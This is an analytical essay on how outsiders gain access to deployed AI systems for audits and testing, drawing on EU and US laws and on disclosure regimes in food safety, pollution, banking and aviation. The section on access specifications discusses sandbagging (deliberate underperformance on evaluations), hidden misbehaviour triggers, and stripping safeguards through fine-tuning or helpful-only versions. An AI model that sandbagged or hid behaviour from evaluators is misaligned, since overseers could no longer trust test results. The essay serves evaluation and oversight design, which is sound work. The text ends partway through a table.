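# Outside access to AI companies' systems: common interfaces, reporting duties and audits

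## What outsiders can and cannot see of a deployed AI system

Outside access to AI companies' systems means the arrangements that let people who do not work for an AI developer find out how its products behave. A developer is the company that trains a model and usually also runs products built on it. Some of these arrangements are technical, such as an interface through which a researcher can test a model or study how people use it. Others are legal, such as duties to publish information and report serious incidents, and audits by an outside body. They all exist because developers know far more about their systems than regulators, researchers or the public do.

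*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scorecard, gives a rough measure of what outsiders can see. It scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was just over 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall is probably due to changes in the index, since the team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. But part of it reflects less disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025. Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model (training data and computing power) and what happens after release (who uses the model, for what, and with what effects).

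Current and former employees of AI companies made the same complaint in a 2024 open letter, which ITPro quoted in *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*. They wrote that the companies had "only weak obligations" to share what they know with governments and none to share it with civil society. As of December 2026, the obligations to governments are stronger than they were then.

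### The parts of a system, and who sees them

A deployed AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude typically combines a core model with smaller models, other software and tools, as Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*. The core model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. System instructions are text that the company places ahead of every conversation to set the model's manner and supply current facts. Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that check a question or an answer and can block it. Tools let the model search the web or run code. Logs record what users asked and what the system did. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the company can show or withhold that text too.

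An ordinary user sees little besides the system's answers. Anthropic publishes system instructions for its Claude apps, but its *System prompts* page lists one version per model, which applies to some chats with web search switched off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish.

A paying customer who connects through the API (application programming interface, a defined way for one program to send requests to another) gets more control and a little more information than a user of the public app. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, the company bills API customers for the model's reasoning but does not show it to them. They can see how many tokens (the small chunks of text in which models read and write) the reasoning took, and for some models they can request a summary. In the guide's sample response, the customer pays for 1,186 output tokens but can read only 162,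 because the other 1,024 are reasoning. API customers may also be using a different product from the one the public uses. For example, Anthropic's updates to its app instructions do not apply to its API.

What a regulator sees depends on what the company volunteers and what the law lets the regulator demand. In the European Union, regulators can now demand a lot, at least on paper. *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), part of the EU AI Act, lets the European Commission require a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. *Article 92*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, also lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, either because the documents were not enough or because it is investigating systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the technical detail. It entered into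 force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission may ask for API access, source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and alter the system's state in the middle of an interaction. It may also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and make the developer switch off any logging that would track its evaluators.

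The Commission can use these powers to demand access case by case, by formal decision, but they do not give it continuous access to the system. The list covers the model and its technical components. It does not name records of users' conversations, which the Commission would probably have to request as further information under Article 91.

Employees see the most, but not all of them see everything, as the regulation's own talk of "levels" suggests.

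| Part of the system | User | Paying API customer | EU regulator | Employee with the right role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing, unless the developer releases them | The same | On formal demand | Full |
| System instructions | Sometimes one published version | The customer's own | On formal demand | Full |
| Filters | Only effects, such as a blocked answer | Mostly effects | On formal demand | Rules and results |
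| Tools | Whatever the app displays | Those the customer connects | On formal demand | Full |
| Reasoning text | Often a summary or nothing | At OpenAI, a token count and sometimes a summary | On formal demand | Full |
| Logs | The user's own history | The customer's own traffic | Not named in the access rules | Subject to internal privacy rules |

The last row is a simplification, because the developer does not always hold the logs. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the model's developer from its host, which runs it on servers, and from the maker of the application. OpenAI is all three for ChatGPT. But the language app Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft hosted a model developed by the French company Mistral. In such cases the application maker receives the users'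 data and the host processes it, often under a promise of confidentiality. When a developer releases its weights openly, anyone with the hardware can host the model, and there may be no central record of use.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI the terms software testers already used for how deeply an outsider can look into a system.

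Black-box access lets outsiders only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, which is enough to reveal patterns of behaviour. For example, a researcher can submit a thousand pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the system favours each name. That may well be enough to answer a question about unlawful discrimination, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Black-box access does not show which part of the system produced the behaviour. If a request for help with a weapon fails, the tester cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. A model that would have complied without the filter poses a rather different risk from one that would have refused.

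Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or some of the activations (the intermediate values the network computes). Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of starting to comply with a dangerous request. A tester who asks 100 times and reads only the answers will see nothing but refusals about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). Over a million such requests, the model would start to comply about a thousand times. A tester who can see the probabilities could spot the risk after a few queries.

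White-box access is full access to a model's weights and activations, with the ability to modify the model. It is typically used for fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. A model that refuses to discuss a subject may still contain knowledge of it. If a short round of fine-tuning brings that knowledge out, the outsider learns that the refusals are easy to remove and that anyone who stole the weights could remove them too.

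Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to material around the model, including source code, documents, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results. With the training data, outsiders can check whether the model was trained on questions from a public test, in which case a high score means little. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses this overlap. Logs also belong in this category, because they show what people ask the system, which outsiders cannot learn by querying it themselves.

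There is some disagreement about the value of black-box access, the shallowest kind. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, and even describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases and leave the flaw in place. These positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. But "guaranteed" is too strong, because it holds only if the auditor is querying the same system as everyone else, and querying alone cannot easily establish that.

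### Disclosure, access and steering

Rules in this area can serve three purposes, which debates about "transparency" tend to conflate. Disclosure means that the company provides information about its system. Access means that outsiders can examine the system themselves. Steering means that the deployed system changes because of what somebody found, ordered or asked for.

If a chatbot gives poor advice on drug doses when people write in Portuguese, a disclosure rule might make the company publish its error rates by language. That helps if the company measured them, but Anderljung and colleagues warn that developers may misstate what they know or have reasons not to look. With access, doctors in Lisbon could run the questions themselves and publish the results, but this alone would not change the chatbot's advice. Somebody would still have to require or persuade the company to fix it, and somebody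 would have to check that the fix worked. Anderljung and colleagues concede that the outside scrutiny they propose matters only to the extent that it changes important decisions, which may mean giving regulators and the public more ways to influence those decisions.

A regime can therefore do one job well and another poorly. The European Commission's evaluation rules provide deep access and at least one blunt means of steering, since in urgent cases the Commission may order interim measures that keep a model off the market. But the rules do little for public disclosure, because the Commission must protect business secrets in the information it obtains.

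### Early proposals

The idea of a controlled interface predates ChatGPT. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers keep their models on their own servers and let people use them without giving out the information needed to copy or alter them. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. The main purpose was to prevent misuse, but the same interface could also serve research. An outside scientist could upload an analysis program, which the developer would run on the private model, and the scientist would receive the results without access to the weights. Shevlane also suggested a central hub that would host many developers' models and make standardised decisions about who could do what with them.

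Shevlane raised the objection that such a scheme gives power to the developers, and answered that governments could regulate the developers' decisions and require a minimum level of access for outside researchers. Such rules are important because without them the company under study chooses who studies it.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues called for a research API. Companies, a government body or a partnership of the two could build it, and a third party could manage it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, said such an API should have tiers of access based on trust, in a comment cited in the NTIA's March 2024 report. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asked policymakers to set up an access programme with an independent intermediary.

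Stein and colleagues proposed that governments link different kinds of information about AI models after release, which are usually kept separate. Integration data show which applications and industries have adopted a model. Usage data show what people do with those applications. Incident and impact data show what went wrong and how society is changing. Most of the value comes from linking them. Fifty complaints about biased CV screening amount to a far higher rate if the tool has screened ten thousand applicants than if it has screened ten million. And if half the employers in a country rely on the same underlying model, one flaw can shut the same people out of jobs at all of those employers.

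In an earlier essay, *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argued that such data was lacking partly because companies worried about competition and privacy, and partly because governments had no power to collect it. They also warned that a state that scans its citizens' conversations with chatbots limits political freedom.

### Common terms in place of private deals

Outside testers still mostly have to negotiate for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found no common framework even for describing access. What testers receive varies from case to case, they often cannot verify the information they are given, and they get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to test Anthropic's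 Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what counts as appropriate.

Charnock and colleagues note that standard access terms would save some negotiation, but the larger benefit is probably that test results from different companies would be easier to compare. If a tester can see word probabilities from one company's system but has only a chat window for another's, the second may appear to have fewer problems only because the tester saw less of it. Standard terms would also weaken what Anderljung and colleagues describe as a de facto veto held by whoever decides on access.

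A fixed test procedure risks becoming a target that companies learn to pass. For that reason, Anderljung and colleagues want standards to specify a test's objectives and leave its methods open. That seems right, and it suggests that the case for standardising the interface and the vocabulary is much stronger than the case for standardising the tests.

Legislatures have meanwhile begun to set some terms by statute. Five laws matter most:

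- The EU AI Act (2024) regulates AI across the Union, including general-purpose models, and is the source of the Commission's powers to demand documents and evaluate models.
- The EU Digital Services Act governs online platforms and search engines. It reached ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, under the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, although Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, tie the new duties to its search function.
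- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the most advanced developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and protects whistleblowers, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises it.
- New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents from 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).
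- Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

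## What transparency rules in other industries achieved

Governments have forced companies to disclose information for over a century, in the United States since at least the Food and Drug Act of 1906, which Congress passed after journalists described filthy conditions in meatpacking plants. Some disclosure rules changed how companies behaved, while others produced paperwork that nobody used. The evidence for two of the most famous successes, restaurant hygiene grades and the US register of toxic pollution, turned out to be weaker than their supporters believed.

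### When disclosure changes behaviour

The best-known theory of disclosure rules comes from researchers based largely at Harvard. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) looked at eighteen policies and concluded that such rules are often ineffective or even counterproductive. An earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), explains the mechanism more fully as an "action cycle". A rule makes a company release new information. Users notice the information, work out what it means for them and change what they do. The company then notices that change, works out what it means for the business and changes its practices. The cycle can break at any of these steps.

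A disclosure rule can change what people do without achieving what lawmakers intended. Congress required nutrition labels mainly to reduce heart disease and cancer by getting people to eat less saturated fat. The labels changed what people bought, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight and used them to look for fewer calories instead.

According to Fung and colleagues, people use information only if it is valuable to them, reaches them when and where they make decisions, and is understandable. US rules on hazardous chemicals at work met all three conditions poorly. Workers understood only about 60% of what the safety sheets said, could read them only after taking the job, and often had no better job to go to. Similar conditions apply to companies. A carmaker that loses sales over a poor safety rating may need three or four years to design a safer car, and a company that cannot tell why its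 sales fell may fix the wrong thing.

Fung and colleagues compared eight US disclosure regimes and rated three as highly effective: corporate financial reporting, restaurant hygiene grades and disclosure of mortgage lending. They rated nutrition labels, toxic pollution reports and workplace chemical warnings as moderately effective, and public reporting of medical errors and advance notice of factory closures as ineffective. Report cards on heart surgery seem to have led some hospitals to favour healthier patients, who make a surgeon's results look better. An AI developer that had to publish scores for only some risks would have a similar incentive to work on those risks rather than the others.

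The mortgage case is probably the most useful of the eight for AI, because it did not depend on ordinary borrowers reading the disclosures. Banks had to publish their lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Campaign groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks, and regulators used them when deciding whether to approve a merger. A bank that wanted to buy a competitor therefore had a reason to lend more fairly. Few people will read a 200-page safety report before using a chatbot, so disclosure about AI will also depend on expert readers, and on whether they can give developers a reason to respond.

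*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) also says that governments should look for another tool when nobody agrees on how to measure the risk, the risk is too hard to explain, or the agency in charge lacks the capacity to run the system. The first condition is a problem for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, says that there is not yet a rigorous science of AI evaluation. I think this is more a reason to be careful about reducing a model's safety to one published grade than an argument against disclosure.

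### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County started requiring restaurants to post a letter grade in the window. Inspectors score each restaurant on a 100-point checklist, taking off points for violations such as rodent droppings or food served twice, and give it an A, a B or a C based on the total. The grade is easy to understand, and diners see it at the door when they are choosing where to eat.

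Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, found that after restaurants began receiving hygiene grades, inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital cases of food poisoning fell by about 20%. In the working-paper version, they concluded that the restaurants themselves must have improved, because diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the health gain. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators cited the food-poisoning result in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

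Ho and colleagues had also believed the result. While planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and the surrounding county, they noticed that hospital cases of food poisoning vary so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. So they reanalysed Los Angeles using data from 1983 to 2009, instead of the 1995 to 1999 data used in the original study.

The original comparison aimed at something like this:

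effect of grading = (change in food poisoning in Los Angeles − change in food poisoning in the rest of California) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change in other digestive illness in the rest of California)

The first bracket removes anything that affected food poisoning across the state. The second removes anything that affected Los Angeles hospitals in general, such as a change in how readily they admitted patients. The remainder should be the effect of the grades, if food poisoning in Los Angeles would otherwise have changed as it did in the rest of the state.

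One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state. Cases in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were falling well before restaurants posted hygiene grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original study's method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading rules, they found almost the same apparent effect.

They also found that the statistical model forced food poisoning and other digestive illnesses outside Los Angeles to follow a single shared trend, although the two were moving in opposite directions. Correcting this alone reduces the estimated fall to about 18%. The original study had also left out campylobacter, one of the two main causes of foodborne illness. With campylobacter included, correcting the model reduces the estimated effect of mandatory grades from about 26% to about 10%, which is too small to distinguish from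 zero in these data.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that cases in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was not significant. They suggested this might be because the Los Angeles rule also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. That could account for some of the fall around 1998, but not for a decline that began four years earlier. I think the outbreak is the better explanation, and that nobody has shown that the grades prevented food poisoning.

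The findings on customers and inspection scores may well hold, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. But higher scores can come from more lenient inspectors as well as cleaner kitchens. Earlier research by Ho, summarised by the Transparency Policy Project, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. The health claim shaped policy for about 15 years before anyone re-examined it, partly because the hospital data were hard to get. That delay is a concern for anyone designing a grade for AI systems.

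### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Two years later the US Congress required manufacturers to report how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical every factory released. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes the requirement as a last-minute addition that few people noticed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and most environmental groups took little interest, because publishing figures seemed weak compared with legal limits and fines.

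Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, and the inventory became the standard example of how publicity alone can clean up an industry. Most of the drop came early, with releases falling by 37% in the first five years and then by about 2% a year for the next five. According to EPA officials, companies had made the cheap changes first.

Publicity was only one cause of the decline in releases. Releases into the air fell most steadily, and from 1990 a new Clean Air Act imposed legal controls on them. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the total reduction in releases into water, for reasons that had little to do with publicity. One had closed, one was running below capacity because demand was weak, and one had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA.

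Most neighbours did not read the pollution data. Fung and colleagues report that it had no apparent effect on house prices and did not prompt the expected local campaigns. Share prices of some heavy polluters fell briefly after the first figures came out. The main users were legislators and regulators, who had wanted stricter rules for years but lacked the numbers to support them. Some companies promised large cuts in pollution almost a year before the first figures were published, presumably because they expected the figures to look bad.

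*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article that reassesses several such programmes, similarly concludes that environmental disclosure mostly fails to change behaviour through persuasion or market pressure, and works best where the information feeds into a legal mechanism. That may slightly understate the effect of publicity, given the early promises. But it matches the mortgage case, and it suggests that an AI transparency law should name in advance who will act on the reports and with what powers.

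Another difficulty is that the companies supply the numbers. Some reported reductions came from new estimating methods or definitions, with no change in the pollution. Others came from swapping a listed chemical for an unlisted one that might be worse. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports of air pollution with readings from EPA monitors and found that large reported drops were not always matched by drops in the readings. The public data can also overstate pollution. Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, looked into a dangerous hot spot of cancer-causing air that the data showed in Portland and found that it did not exist.

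Reporting thresholds can distort the data in subtler ways. A factory that uses a chemical without making or processing it has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If its use falls from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases drop to zero while its actual releases barely change. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) studied how such thresholds affect the conclusions people draw from this kind of data. AI laws also have thresholds, usually based on computing power or revenue, and a model that falls below one would disappear from the public record in the same way.

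The inventory still deserves some credit for its format. Every factory fills in the same form, and the law required electronic publication from the start. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense used the data to launch Scorecard, a website that cost about $450,000 to set up and let people find nearby polluters by postcode. Graham and Miller write that rankings of polluters had previously taken reporters or campaigners months. Soon after the launch, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned its members that they would have to make further cuts.

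The system is still running. For 2023, 21,669 facilities reported 3.3 billion pounds of releases, down 21% over ten years. The EPA reviews the quality of the data after companies submit them. The monitors are a more useful example for AI than these reviews, because they measure the air without relying on the factory's own reports. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is direct testing of the deployed product by outsiders.

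### Common interfaces and common formats

Open banking is the closest precedent for a mandatory access interface. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that only about 3% of personal customers switched banks in a year. It then ordered nine of the largest current account providers to let customers share their account data with other companies through common APIs. The banks had to pay for a separate body to write the standard, under a trustee whose appointment the authority approved. The service opened in January 2018 and had more than ten million users by 2024. The standards body publishes monthly figures on how often the banks' interfaces are available, how fast they respond and how many requests fail.

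The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, by contrast, required banks to give licensed companies access but did not impose one technical standard. Industry groups wrote several, and banks implemented them in different ways, so a company that wanted to serve the whole Union had to build and maintain many connections or pay an intermediary to do it. The EU rules also require a bank that builds a special interface for outsiders to keep it as available and as fast as the one its own customers use, and to publish quarterly statistics on availability and speed. An equivalent rule for AI would be very useful because it would stop a developer from meeting its legal duty with a research API that is slow or usually down.

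Open banking was meant to increase competition, and user numbers do not show whether it did. Someone who links an account to a budgeting app counts as a user even if they never change bank. The companies that used the banking interfaces could also make money from them, so they complained loudly when the interfaces broke. AI access would lack this advantage, because academic researchers have less money and less influence.

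In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began phasing in a rule that public companies file their financial statements in XBRL, a language that attaches a standard label to each figure. Software can then collect the revenue of thousands of companies without anyone retyping it. But companies may create their own labels when no standard one fits, which makes their figures harder to compare. Filings have also contained basic errors, such as a positive number entered as a negative one. In the US, auditors, who must be independent of the company, check the annual accounts but are not required to check the labels. In the EU, auditors check the labels too.

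*Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate* (Blankespoor, Miller and White, 2014) found that, contrary to the Commission's hopes, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of the first companies to adopt the format. A wider gap usually means that some traders know more than others. The paper's explanation was that large investors had the software to exploit the new data and small ones did not. The result covers only the first year, and the effect may have faded as tools spread. Still, a technical feed of AI usage data could easily favour well-funded readers in the same way, unless somebody builds the equivalent of Scorecard.

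The EU's database of content-moderation decisions is the newest of these systems and the closest to AI in scale. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes or restricts a user's post must explain why, and all but the smallest platforms must send a copy of the explanation to this public database, which the European Commission runs. Each record has fixed fields, such as the ground for the decision and whether software made it. The largest platforms began reporting in September 2023.

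*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. It compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a notable share of the data was inconsistent. X's data was the least consistent. The paper also suggested that the form's fields did not fully suit what platforms needed to report, so the form is partly at fault. The comparison was possible only because the platforms had to report the same activity in two places, which someone designing reporting rules could require on purpose.

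The records also leave out the posts. A researcher can count how many posts a platform removed as hate speech but cannot judge whether they were hate speech. Approved researchers can request platform data for that purpose through a separate process under the Act.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

The regimes described so far apply to companies. Aviation also has a well-established system for individuals to report problems, which they often know about long before those problems show up in statistics. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after the crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

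The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all submit them. NASA removes the names, analyses the reports, sends out alerts about hazards and keeps a public database. It has received more than two million reports.

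A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, but only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has no other recent violation. The FAA can still record a finding that the pilot broke a rule if it learned of the event some other way. By giving up some penalties for honest mistakes, the authorities learn about near misses that they would otherwise rarely hear about.

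It is hard to say how many accidents this system has prevented, because flying became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons. Voluntary reports are good at showing that a hazard exists, but they cannot show how common it is, since a rise in reports may only mean that more people wrote in. An AI equivalent would probably have the same strength and weakness, and it would need a recipient that employees and testers do not fear.

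### When only the company holds the evidence

Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco and fossil fuels to show what can happen without transparency rules. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The first US warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous", and the companies fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on the packet. The internal documents came out only through lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

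The oil industry also played down risks that its own research had identified. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later modelled global warming with considerable accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had warned its own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

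Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these cases that disclosure is necessary but not enough, and that outsiders must be able to verify what companies say. They add that AI companies' motives may well differ from those of the companies in these cases, and that many AI companies have voluntarily published safety frameworks. Both histories were also selected because they went badly, and nobody can know how much sooner governments would have acted if there had been an independent assessor.

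A more important difference, I think, is that much of the evidence about a chatbot's effects, such as how often it gives dangerous medical advice to real people, is in the developer's logs. This makes the AI case worse. Doctors could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, and academic scientists could measure carbon dioxide themselves. Companies in those industries could delay action by spreading doubt, but they could not keep the basic facts from being discovered.

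### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who reports | Format | Who checks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades, Los Angeles | County inspectors; the restaurant posts the result | One letter in the window | The inspectors themselves | Higher scores; the fall in food poisoning is disputed |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Factories and other facilities | Standard form, public database | EPA reviews; air monitors offer a partial test | Reported releases fell 46% in 11 years, for several reasons |
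| Open banking, UK | Nine large banks, at the customer's request | One common API | Standards body publishes performance figures | Over ten million users; effect on competition unclear |
| Open banking, EU | Banks, at the customer's request | Several competing API standards | National regulators; banks publish quarterly statistics | Access, but uneven connections |
| Machine-readable accounts | Public companies | Labelled figures (XBRL) | Auditors check the labels in the EU but need not in the US | Faster analysis; custom labels and errors; early gains may have gone to large investors |
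| EU content-moderation database | Online platforms | Fixed fields for each decision | Researchers, by comparison with other reports | Hundreds of millions of records within months, many inconsistent |
| Aviation safety reports | Pilots and other staff | Confidential written report | NASA analysts | Over two million reports; effect on accidents unmeasured |
| Tobacco and fossil fuels | Nobody had to share internal research | None | Courts, decades later | Long public campaigns of doubt, then lawsuits |

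## Specifying what access to the model includes

Under the UK's open banking order, a separate body specified exactly what each bank's interface had to do, but AI has no equivalent. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as one way of complying with the AI Act. The code commits them to giving outside testers "sufficient access, information, time and resources". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the meaning of "sufficient" is still unclear.

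An access specification lists which version of the system the assessor gets, what the assessor may do with it, which documents come with it, and how long the access lasts. It should start from the question the assessor wants to answer, because every item reduces the developer's secrecy or security, or costs it money.

### The items on the list

A test result describes only the version that the assessor tested, and developers update their products often. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 AI researchers, eight of whom complained that APIs lacked important information about the models behind them. They also describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to a training method, and learned after publication that the developer had not used it. A specification should therefore require the developer to provide an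 exact version identifier with every answer, and to keep that version available after newer ones replace it so that others can repeat the test. These requirements reveal few secrets, but somebody has to pay to keep an old model running.

The version tested before release should be close to the one the public will get. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, asks for a version with the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards that the developer plans to use.

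SecureBio also asks for a version without safeguards. This can mean switching off the filters or providing a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the assessor cannot tell whether it could have planned one. Assessors can use the unprotected version to find out what an attacker would gain by getting round the safeguards, and the ordinary version to test how hard that is. The unprotected version is one of the riskiest things a developer can hand over, because a malicious or careless tester could use it, or let someone else use it, for a real attack.

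A model's intermediate reasoning can help show whether it failed at a task or did not try. When the testing organisation METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Even with that access, the evidence is not conclusive, since a model can leave things out of its written reasoning. Developers also have reason to guard this reasoning, because a competitor could train a model on it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add that revealing it might make a model easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring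 its safety training.

An assessor who can see output probabilities can estimate rare behaviour from far fewer queries. Charnock and colleagues cite research that also used these probabilities to work out details of a model's size and internal design. Access can also include control over the sampling settings, which determine how random the choice of each token is. At the lowest setting the model always picks the most likely token, so an assessor who can use only that setting will miss unusual answers that some users receive.

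An assessor with access to activations can train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern inside the network, such as one that accompanies sandbagging. An outsider who sees activations may also be able to reconstruct parts of the model. A well-designed interface can reduce that risk. Bucknall and Trager point out that training a probe does not necessarily require seeing the activation values. The developer's server could do the calculation and return only the result. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. The evidence that such methods find more problems comes from models with public weights.

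An assessor can also fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, by uploading examples for the developer to train it on using the developer's own servers. Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access, and reserve white-box for fine-tuning in which the assessor also sets the mathematical objective. The specification should say that the fine-tuning is unfiltered, because a developer that screens uploads for harmful content will block the examples that a safety test needs. If those examples leak, other people could use them to remove the model's safeguards.

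Rate limits can decide whether a test is possible. A test that needs 40,000 messages takes less than seven hours at 100 messages a minute, but five and a half days without a break at five a minute. Price matters too. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments became "pretty expensive" when they had to be large enough for statistically significant results, although OpenAI did offer subsidised access to some researchers. High limits also carry a risk, because anyone who can send a very large number of queries can train an imitation of the model on its answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. A reasonable compromise is a high limit for named accounts that expire when the test ends.

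Charnock and colleagues divide the supporting documents into four groups: training data, the configuration of the deployed system, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. A developer can share a little or a lot of each. For test results, the minimum is a yes-or-no assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. This kept almost all of OpenAI's information private, but METR could not check it. A fuller disclosure describes the test methods and sample sizes. The fullest includes complete reports and transcripts, which show whether a poor score reflects a weak model or a weak test. But a transcript of a biology test may contain dangerous details about a pathogen.

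The last item is time. According to Charnock and colleagues, assessors with three weeks or less can usually run the tests they already have, but they cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but testers have often had a week or less. More time exposes few secrets by itself, but it ties up the developer's staff, can delay a release, and gives a thief longer to steal a tester's password. The model may also change so much during a long test before release that the results describe a version nobody will use.

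These items also affect one another. A team with five days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents. Output probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because they reduce the number of samples the team needs. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. For example, a hidden trigger for misbehavior may be very hard to find by querying the model, even for someone who has read all the training data.

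### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues group these items into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before. They designed the levels for testing dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
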